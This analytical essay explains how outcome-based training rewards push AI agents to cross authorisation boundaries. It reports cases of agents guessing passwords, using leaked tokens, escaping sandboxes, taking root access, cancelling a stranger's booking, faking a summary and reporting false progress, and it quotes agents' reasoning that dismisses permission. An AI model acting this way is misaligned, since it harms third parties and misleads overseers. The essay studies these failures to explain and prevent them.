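# Why AI agents guess passwords and exceed their authority to finish long tasks

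## Agents, rewards and permission

In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini got into the computer systems of three real companies during a security test that was meant to target a fictional one. Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems, and used login details it found in a public repository to get into the other two.

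The Gemini case raises the question of why AI systems, in security tests and well beyond them, sometimes finish tasks by means nobody permitted. One explanation is that their training scores depend only on whether they finish. If exceeding its permissions doesn't lower a system's score, training will tend to produce systems that exceed their permissions. Alternatively, the task may have no permitted solution, or the system may be wrong about where it is and what it may touch. Google described the Gemini case as a mistake of this last kind. New Vision's *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, on "websites it thought were part of the test".

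### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent often works with nobody watching. Tuquero (2026) notes in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that people give an agent resources such as internet access and their personal information so that it can work unsupervised.

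An agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command and reports the output. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer to the user. Because the model only writes text, it can affect files, accounts or other people's computers only through requests that the harness carries out. This makes the harness a natural place to put limits.

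A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each one lengthens the prompt, and a model can only read so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. A limit the user mentioned in passing two hundred steps earlier can then affect what the model does only if the shorter version includes it.

A long-horizon task takes an agent hundreds or thousands of steps, with feedback mostly at the end. At any step the agent may face a choice between an authorised route, which stays within the permission it has, and an unauthorised shortcut. Even a small tendency to take the shortcut adds up. If the chance is one in a thousand at each step, the chance of at least one shortcut over 500 steps is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, and over 2,000 steps it is about 86%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally risky. In real runs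 they are neither, since an agent that has tried permitted methods and failed has fewer of them left. Even so, the risk does seem to grow with the length of the task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it.

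Long tasks are also harder to supervise. Nobody reads every step of a thousand-step task, so the principal tends to rely on the agent's final report. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran an agent through 54 cycles of work on an open-ended task and measured the result of each cycle. The agent reported an improvement every time, but in 56% of the cycles the measured result had stayed flat or got worse. This was a small pilot on one kind of task, but it suggests that an agent's reports of success can be unreliable.

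### Learning from a score

Agents gain much of their skill at long tasks through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a program or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring attempts less likely. Developers repeat this across many tasks.

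The update depends on the attempt and its score, not on the developers' intentions. If an attempt with forty sensible steps and one improper one scores well, all forty-one steps become somewhat more likely.

How much this matters depends on what the score takes into account. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result passes a check. For programming tasks, the check is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the expected output. For mathematics, it is often a comparison with the known answer. Developers like such checks because they are inexpensive and, unlike human raters, can't be swayed by flattery. But a check that looks only at the answer gives the same score to an agent that worked it out and to one that copied it from somewhere it should not have. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian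 and colleagues (2026), observes that people often assume these checks resist cheating because they are objective.

### Misspecification, hacking and gaming

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted. More precisely, Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it ranks behaviours differently from the designers' true objective. On this definition, misspecification is a property of the reward alone, so a reward can be misspecified even if the agent never exploits it during training.

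A model reward hacks when it earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

Specification gaming is a near-synonym with a broader meaning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", such as a student copying another student's homework to get the right answers. The specification can be a reward function or an instruction that a user gives long after training has ended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested the second case in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*,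 using models that were not being trained or rewarded during the test. They gave the models a batch of small tasks, one of which had an empty description file, and told them that a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary.

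Many writers use "reward hacking" for two different things, and the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that this does real damage. One is exploiting a misspecified reward, which can only happen in a training process. The other is "task gaming", which means cheating on a task set in the prompt. Either can occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter because its raters scored flattery highly has exploited a bad reward without cheating at any task. A good reward, meanwhile, might teach a model to be persistent, and that persistence might lead it to cheat when it meets a task it can't do honestly. The essay describes this second route as speculation.

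Catching an agent in a shortcut does not establish that its training reward was at fault. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has treated cheating on its tests as evidence that a model learned to cheat in training. The essay's author replies that this is one of several plausible causes.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after a round of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, the later model gamed its specifications more often, by between 32% and 170%, so this kind of training probably does raise the rate. Part of the rise may be due to competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them. The comparison can't establish whether the later models had been rewarded for cheating in training or had generalised from honest work, and the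 paper leaves that question open.

### A working password is not a permission

None of these terms covers permission. Authorisation is what the principal and the system's owner permit an agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do.

For example, an office manager might ask an agent to compile a list of the year's supplier invoices by Friday. The agent has an account on the shared drive, where it finds the invoices for January to November. December's are still in the accounting system, where the agent has no account. On the shared drive it also finds a handover note from a bookkeeper who left in the spring, with her username and password for the accounting system, and the password works.

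The agent can now finish the list, but nobody has given it permission to do so this way. The manager asked for a list, and the finance department decides who may use the accounting system. A login page checks only whether the password is correct, not how the person or program entering it got it. The agent is authorised to ask finance for the December invoices, or to hand over a list without December and say that it is missing. If the only check is whether the list covers all twelve months, a list completed without permission will pass by Friday, but an honest partial list will fail.

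Limits on an agent's authority can be enforced by a barrier or only stated in words, and Codex uses both. Bolin describes a sandbox that restricts what the agent's own command line can do, and a message in the prompt that specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user first. The sandbox does not cover tools the user has connected from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits. Where there is no barrier, whether the agent stays within its authority depends on whether the model follows the message.

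Much authorisation is never written down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, that covers nearly every useful thing an agent does, since people use agents to avoid spelling out the steps. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw in training, because finding a hidden efficiency is often just what one wants from an intelligent agent. A better test is whether the principal and the owner of the system have agreed to this kind of step, or plainly would if asked. Using the bookkeeper's password fails this test because the finance department gave it only to her, for her own job.

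### From a boat race to real accounts

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of reward hacking. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

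Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed two ways in which a badly written objective leads to harm. One was reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. The other was negative side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything the robot might damage. The paper suggests that the objective should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

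The agent with the bookkeeper's password is more like the robot with the vase than the boat, which never finished the race. The office manager gets exactly the list she asked for, and the damage is to something her request left out. Both cases are reward misspecification, but they need different remedies. A more accurate check on the finished list would catch an agent that invented the December invoices, but not one that copied them from a system it wasn't authorized to use.

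These early failures carried over to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) rewrote a classic set of small grid puzzles as text. Each puzzle has a visible score and a hidden safety objective that the score leaves out. Before any training on the puzzles, language models collected the visible score and did poorly on the hidden objective. Training models on the visible score widened the gap between the two.

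The main change was in what agents could reach. OpenAI could call the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" because nothing in the lagoon belonged to anyone. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that systems with direct control over the world can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct, and Krakovna and colleagues had imagined a traffic-routing system whose designers never considered that it might discover security holes in the road network's software. By August 2026, a real case had occurred on a smaller scale. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list without permission from the gym or the stranger.

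Language models also know about rules, whereas the boat-racing agent had no concept of a race or a rule. They have read a great deal about passwords and who may use them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which traces the July intrusion back to the boat race, quotes from one agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before acting. The agent noted that it was using a leaked token against an outside company. It wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and a few words later, "Yet goal solution." The agent therefore had a concept of permission when it used the token.

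## Why a reward for finishing favours the unauthorised route

An outcome reward doesn't take into account whether the agent respects a limit, so the agent's knowledge of that limit doesn't affect what training reinforces.

### What the formula leaves out

Let $\tau$ stand for one complete run of an agent, from the request to the final answer. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes a training method for long tasks, writes the outcome reward as 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the developers also subtract a small charge $c$ for each step, so that the agent doesn't dawdle. The reward is then

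$$R(\tau) = s(\tau) - c\,n(\tau)$$

where $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $n$ is the number of steps. The principal cares about more than this. A slightly fuller account of what the run is worth to the principal might be

$$V(\tau) = s(\tau) - c\,n(\tau) - a\,g(\tau) + b\,q(\tau)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the agent exceeded its authority, $q$ is 1 if it asked a useful question, and the weights $a$ and $b$ express how much these things matter. The training reward $R$ is the same formula with $a$ and $b$ set to zero. Nobody has to decide that authorisation is worthless for this to happen, since leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues describe the step from $V$ to $R$ as compression: a rich set of concerns shrinks to one number.

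A zero weight does harm mainly when exceeding the agent's authority would help it finish. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could give up a little of that feature to get more of one in its objective. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's overall loss can be arbitrarily large, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough.

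The theorem's reasoning applies wherever an agent can improve its chance of finishing by complying less. The theorem itself doesn't apply directly, because authorisation isn't a resource like money or screen space.

### An invoice behind an expired login

Take an invented case. An agent must fetch an invoice from a supplier's website, but its login has expired. It earns 1 for the invoice, less 0.001 for each step. It can do one of three things:

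- Search the places it may look, such as old emails and the shared drive. This takes 100 steps and turns up the invoice 30% of the time.
- Guess the password. This takes 20 steps and works 50% of the time.
- Stop and ask the principal for a new login. This takes 5 steps, and the run ends without an invoice.

The average reward is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.20$ for searching, $0.5 - 0.02 = 0.48$ for guessing, and $-0.005$ for asking. Training therefore favours guessing most and asking least.

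The principal would score these choices differently. Suppose the principal deducts 5 for any password guess, whether or not it works, because a guess could lock the account or damage relations with the supplier. A useful question earns 0.4, because the principal can renew the login and get the invoice later.

| Route | Chance of invoice | Steps | Average training reward | Average value to the principal |
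|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search where permitted | 30% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Guess the password | 50% | 20 | 0.48 | −4.52 |
| Stop and ask | 0% | 5 | −0.005 | 0.395 |

The order reverses completely. The numbers are made up, but the principal's ranking depends very little on them. Guessing comes last whenever the loss per guess is above 0.28, roughly a quarter of the invoice's value.

In training, the step penalty takes 0.08 more from the score for searching than for guessing, so searching scores higher only if its chance of success is more than 8 percentage points higher. If searching works 30% of the time, guessing scores higher as long as it works more than 22% of the time. Without the step penalty, guessing would still lead by 0.50 to 0.30. Asking scores lower than even a search with a one-in-ten chance of success, because the run ends when the agent asks. Developers can fix the example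 by adding the missing terms back to the reward, if they know what those terms are.

An experiment in simulated medicine offers some evidence of the same pressure against asking. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on three tasks, one of which was deciding whether to renew a prescription. The model could ask for findings before committing to an action. Each question lowered the reward, which otherwise depended on the final action. Training on this outcome reward often raised the model's average score but also taught it to commit too early, sometimes after a single question. Even a model that had learned to gather evidence carefully began to ask fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases.

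Questions in these tasks could raise the final score by revealing the right action. I expect the pressure against asking about the login to be stronger, because that question can't improve the score.

 The evidence is thin on the high-risk cases, since the held-out set for one of the three tasks, diagnosis, contained only two of them.

### One score for every step

An agent doesn't need to work out these averages. Training finds them by trial and error. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. The method then computes

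$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which is how far the attempt scored above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Every token in the attempt, meaning every word or fragment of a word that the model wrote, gets this same number, and its sign determines whether training makes the token more or less likely.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the invoice task. Six search, and two of those succeed. Two guess, and one succeeds. Two stop and ask. The average reward is 0.235 and the standard deviation is about 0.455. Each token in the run with the successful guess gets +1.64, including those for the guess and those for blameless steps like opening the website and filing the invoice. The failed guess gets −0.56, so guessing averages +0.54 over its two runs. Asking gets −0.53, and searching averages almost zero. One round of training therefore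 pushes the model towards guessing and away from asking.

A misspecified reward can reinforce password guessing only if the model tries it during training. Murphy and Saenz likewise point out that training can't reinforce useful behaviour that a model never produces. A model that starts out very reluctant to guess passwords may go through training without discovering that guessing works. Long runs give it more opportunities to discover this.

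Long runs also make the single score less informative, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information however many decisions led to it. Working out which turns in a run deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work on this problem, puts typical agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns and cites one programming set-up where runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Researchers have proposed dozens of credit assignment methods, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, still calls an outcome reward spread over the whole run "the workhorse".

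Rewarding an agent for finishing can reinforce a lot of poor behaviour. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the successful runs of a small model trained with GRPO. About 42% of its actions in a simulated household, and 40% in a simulated online shop, were unreasonable, meaning they didn't match any valid move in a map built from successful runs. Training still reinforced these actions. Good actions can also lose credit. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two shopping runs in which the agent made the same correct click and bought the right product. Under a method that discounts slower successes, the click received a credit of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

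Better credit assignment probably helps with wasted steps, but it may not stop unauthorised ones. When Ding and colleagues inserted four unreasonable steps into the history of one run, the success rate from that point fell from 82% to 58%. Because such steps lower the chance of success, a method that can tell them apart from useful steps will discourage them.

A successful password guess is different because it did cause the success, so a method that identifies the decisive step will give it *more* credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model cites the turns that mattered, and cited turns that recur in successful runs and never appear in failed ones get extra weight. This beat the strongest alternative by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points on hard search tasks. But if the agent's guesses appeared only in runs that got the invoice, the same rule would strengthen guessing.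 Consistent with this, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that refining credit assignment did not stop the hacking in its grid puzzles. Credit assignment only determines which steps caused the score, so it can't correct a score that omits something.

### When a stand-in reward is hackable

The invoice example shows one reward failing in one situation. Skalse and colleagues, whose formal definition of reward hacking came up earlier, asked when this kind of failure is possible at all. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $R$. A stand-in reward $R$ and a true reward $V$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

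$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi')$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the training reward while reducing the value to the principal. For example, switching from "always search" to "always guess" raises the reward from 0.20 to 0.48 but lowers the value to the principal from 0.20 to −4.52.

Leaving something out doesn't always make a reward hackable. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can earn more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. Roughly, an omission is safe here if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. (In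 the two-room case, the omitted room matters exactly as much as each included one, which produces ties but no reversals.) Leaving out authorisation fails this test badly in the invoice example, where the omitted term is worth 5 and the invoice is worth 1.

Their main theorem is more pessimistic. If the agent can adopt any policy, including ones that choose at random, then the only unhackable stand-ins are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones that score every policy the same. The argument is easiest to follow for agents that can flip a coin at the start and stick with the result:

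1. Suppose the two rewards never disagree about which of two policies is better, and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the agent play the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, its average score under each reward slides from the minimum to the maximum.
3. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures under the first reward, and one under the second. If the two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other.
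4. The rewards never disagree, so the mixtures must be the same. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when it is used as a stand-in for someone's broader values. There is an exception when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later supplied a corrected theorem for that case. Language models choose each token with some probability, so the general result seems to fit them better than the exception.

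Still, calling a reward "hackable" is a weak claim. It means that some change in policy would raise the reward while making the true result worse, but training may never lead to that change. The definition also counts harmless disagreements between the reward and the true goal. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, yet its reward is hackable because a policy could have high true value and a low dishwashing score.

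*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before training, and requires the stand-in to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Hacking then occurs if optimising the stand-in produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This definition fits the invoice case well. Suppose the base model always searches. None of its runs contains a guess or a question, so $R$ and $V$ are identical on all of them, and developers who checked the reward against those runs would see no disagreement. $R$ and $V$ differ only once training has moved the model to behaviour that the check didn't cover.

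### Whether capability makes it worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on how reward hacking varies with an agent's capability. They built nine misspecified rewards across four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on these and measured their true rewards. For some of the misspecified rewards, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

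In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed went up because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

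The pandemic simulation is closer to the authorisation problem because its reward covered health and the economy but left out the political damage caused by restrictions. The larger model imposed restrictions much earlier, before there were obvious signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging.

The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as models got larger. Hacking occurred even where the stand-in and the true reward were positively correlated. In one of the other four cases, a version of the Atari game, more capable agents did better on both rewards because flying well raised both.

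These were small networks trained from scratch, and later work on language models complicates the trend. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with visible tests, then scored the results on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero. In the grid puzzles, by contrast, using larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did not stop the hacking.

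The invoice example suggests how both results could be right. Suppose a better model raises the success rate of searching from 30% to 60% but is no better at guessing. Searching then scores 0.50 and beats guessing at 0.48. If the success rate of guessing also rises, say to 70%, guessing leads again by 0.68 to 0.50. The effect of extra capability therefore depends on which route it improves more. SpecBench mostly measures whether a model can do the work properly, and stronger models can. Its results are less reassuring about tasks where the permitted route is closed.

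### A reward as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that even a better reward will always be incomplete, for reasons that economists and lawyers know from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts never do, because the drafters can't foresee everything, thinking through and writing down each case costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

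Reward designers face much the same limits. They fail to anticipate side effects, have finite engineering time, and don't know how to turn some goals into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also borrow the result that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong incentives on those parts draw effort away from the rest. A garage that pays mechanics per completed repair, for instance, gives them a reason to recommend repairs that nobody needs. Similarly, a reward for finished tasks measures whether the agent finished but not whether it stayed within bounds.

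Incomplete contracts nevertheless work fairly well between people, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that carries boxes and breaks the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she understands the contract to include unwritten terms. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws a similar parallel with implied authority, the legal doctrine about what an agent may do beyond its express instructions. It adds that computer science has given too little attention to third parties, which would include the supplier whose website the agent is trying to enter.

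Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict, in context, which actions a community would condemn. They think loading a list of norms into the machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Whether a robot carrying boxes may break a vase in its path depends on whether the boxes contain urgent medical supplies or the vase is sacred. Similarly, guessing a password is wrong on a supplier's website but fine in a security test that permits it.

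The evidence favours the misspecification account over the view that agents overstep because they can't work out the unwritten terms, and so need better understanding rather than a different reward. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, argues that language models are already very good at reconstructing the missing terms of human contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then chose to break them when it was convenient. Since the agents broke terms they had agreed to, a failure to infer unwritten ones can't be the whole problem. The study concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives to comply.

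Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that an AI system must predict which actions people would condemn and also assign negative weight to those actions. The second requirement fits this evidence. In the formula for $V$, prediction supplies $g$ and the negative weight is $a$. If $a$ is zero, guessing the password would still earn 0.48 in training, even if the agent were certain that guessing is forbidden. The contract view is therefore better understood as an extension of the misspecification account. It explains why the weight is normally missing, and suggests that a system could get it from outside the designers' list, by anticipating how people would judge the action.

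A misspecified reward that leaves out authorisation only partly explains why an agent guesses a password. Employers often pay people for finished work under contracts that never mention passwords, and most employees don't break into a supplier's website when a login expires. An incomplete reward is therefore compatible with good behaviour if something else restrains the agent. The explanation also depends on whether the model never had that restraint or had it and lost it in training.

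## How training reinforces boundary crossing

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of past attempts at tasks. These included attempts from the training of the model behind most of the intrusion, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The review found cases in which training had rewarded agents for crossing boundaries.

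### Two shortcuts that earned a reward

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched its own. The agent found a security flaw, used it to reach the hidden copy, and put the original code into its submission. It earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In the chain of thought OpenAI quotes, the agent asked whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." Under a method like GRPO, a high score makes the agent more likely to dismiss such doubts as well as to copy the code.

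Another agent had to publish a post on a social media site hosted inside its test environment. The instructions required the post's "updated" time to show a particular date and hour, but the interface had no way to set it. After searching broadly, the agent found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to get root access, which is full control of the machine, and changed the time. This also earned a positive reward.

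The two tasks were faulty in different ways. An agent could have rebuilt the library honestly, and a check on where the code came from would have caught the copying. The timestamp task was impossible, so an agent that stayed within bounds could only fail it. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but its infrastructure is sometimes unstable, small configuration errors slip in, and the training runs are so large that it is difficult to ensure every task has a working intended solution.

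### What the rise in probing measures

OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents probed most often when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken. According to OpenAI's companion post, they mainly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of the tools provided.

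OpenAI published a chart of the rise that covers part of this one run. Neither the caption nor the accompanying text gives the rate at the start or the end, or the size of the increase. The chart also shows only how often agents probed, not how often probing worked or earned a reward. This omission matters because training reinforces probing only if it earns a reward. OpenAI confirms that probing was rewarded in cases like the timestamp one, but the same curve could come from a handful of rewarded cases or from thousands.

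Part of the rise could have other causes. If attempts got longer during the run, agents would have had more time to get stuck and start looking around. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor, with hindsight, to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the chart probably shows those more reliably than new kinds.

### How a faulty task becomes a habit

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task whose intended tool is broken. In nine, it stays within bounds and fails. In the tenth, it probes the environment, finds a workaround and passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. GRPO therefore gives every token in the successful attempt a credit of +3.0, and every token in the failed attempts −0.33.

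Now suppose the tool works, so six of the nine permitted attempts also pass. The average rises to 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.46, and the same shortcut earns a credit of only +0.65. The shortcut earns more than four times as much credit when the tool is broken, because none of the other attempts can pass. Training on the broken task also discourages all nine attempts that stayed within the limits, including any that stopped to report the fault.

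With a plain pass-or-fail reward, if all ten attempts at a broken task fail, they score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. The task does no direct harm until one attempt succeeds by crossing a boundary. Training then makes similar attempts more likely, which makes further successes more likely.

The agent's method of changing the timestamp was specific to that machine and would probably be useless on the next task, but the steps leading up to it would transfer: noticing that the intended tool doesn't work, finding out what else is within reach, and testing it for weaknesses. A model uses the same internal numbers for every task, so training repeatedly strengthens whatever its successful runs have in common. Across many different broken tasks, those runs share the search for a workaround. Wang and colleagues argue that this can go further, and that the model can learn to treat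 the evaluator as an object separate from the task and look for ways of satisfying it that are easier than doing the work.

OpenAI concludes that reinforcing this behaviour during training "may have contributed" to the research model's use of similar techniques in the July security tests. That caution seems right to me because, although the behaviour's rise in training is consistent with this explanation, OpenAI describes no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks.

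Penalising all probing would be a poor fix. OpenAI cautions that useful ingenuity and cheating are hard to separate in training, and the caveat has some merit. Most of the cheating it found consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which programmers do every day. An agent that inspects system settings after a tool fails may also be debugging. The caveat is less convincing for the two cases above. The library task expressly withheld the original code, and a request to set the time on a post doesn't plausibly include permission to take over the machine.

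Adding another term to the reward can also backfire. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents, cites a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

### Whether learning to cheat spreads further

Rewarding a model for cheating might also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model knowledge of ways to make programming tests pass without solving the problem, either in the prompt or through extra training on invented articles and blog posts that described the tricks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its real training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also misbehaved in unrelated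 evaluations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters on competition programming problems. The tests for each problem had three known weaknesses, and most of the reward depended on passing the tests.

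In one version of this experiment, the prompt described the tricks and explicitly asked the model not to use them, but the score was not based on whether the model complied. All four models still learned to use the tricks under most of the settings tried.

The evidence for wider misalignment was less consistent. In the four prompted runs with the most egregious misbehaviour, the models' misalignment rate averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across the evaluations. In the runs where models learned to cheat from the invented documents alone, the average was between 5.7% and 12.8%. One evaluation, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase in the document runs, with rates from 15% to 65%. Two of the four models never learned to cheat from the documents.

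Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. In the document runs, the 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The result for the smallest model was less clear because its control had also become more misaligned. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, also raised misalignment in the two larger models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this. Some of the wider effect may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating.

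This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to cheat even when its instructions forbid it, which is enough to explain why an agent would guess a password. It is weaker evidence that cheating makes a model behave worse in general.

Some models in the study cheated while their written reasoning described an honest solution, so OpenAI's counts could be too low if its review relied heavily on chains of thought.

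### Whether agents pursue reward

An agent working for a customer gets no reward, however the task ends, so it may seem odd to explain its behaviour by a score it received only in training. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the best-known version of this objection. Reward strengthens some of a model's tendencies during training, but it doesn't follow that the model represents reward, let alone aims for it.

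The misspecification account is consistent with all of this. It requires only that training strengthened a tendency to cross boundaries and that the tendency remains after training. A model can learn to look for a way around every obstacle without any concept of a score.

Turner's argument doesn't show that models never pursue reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes two separate dangers, that models may act deceptively to get more reward and that they may learn misaligned goals that carry over beyond training. Finding out which of these a given model exhibits requires testing, and researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, have found a way to test for the first.

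*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, the user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 after seeing a stray block of data that indicates a grader rewards even numbers.

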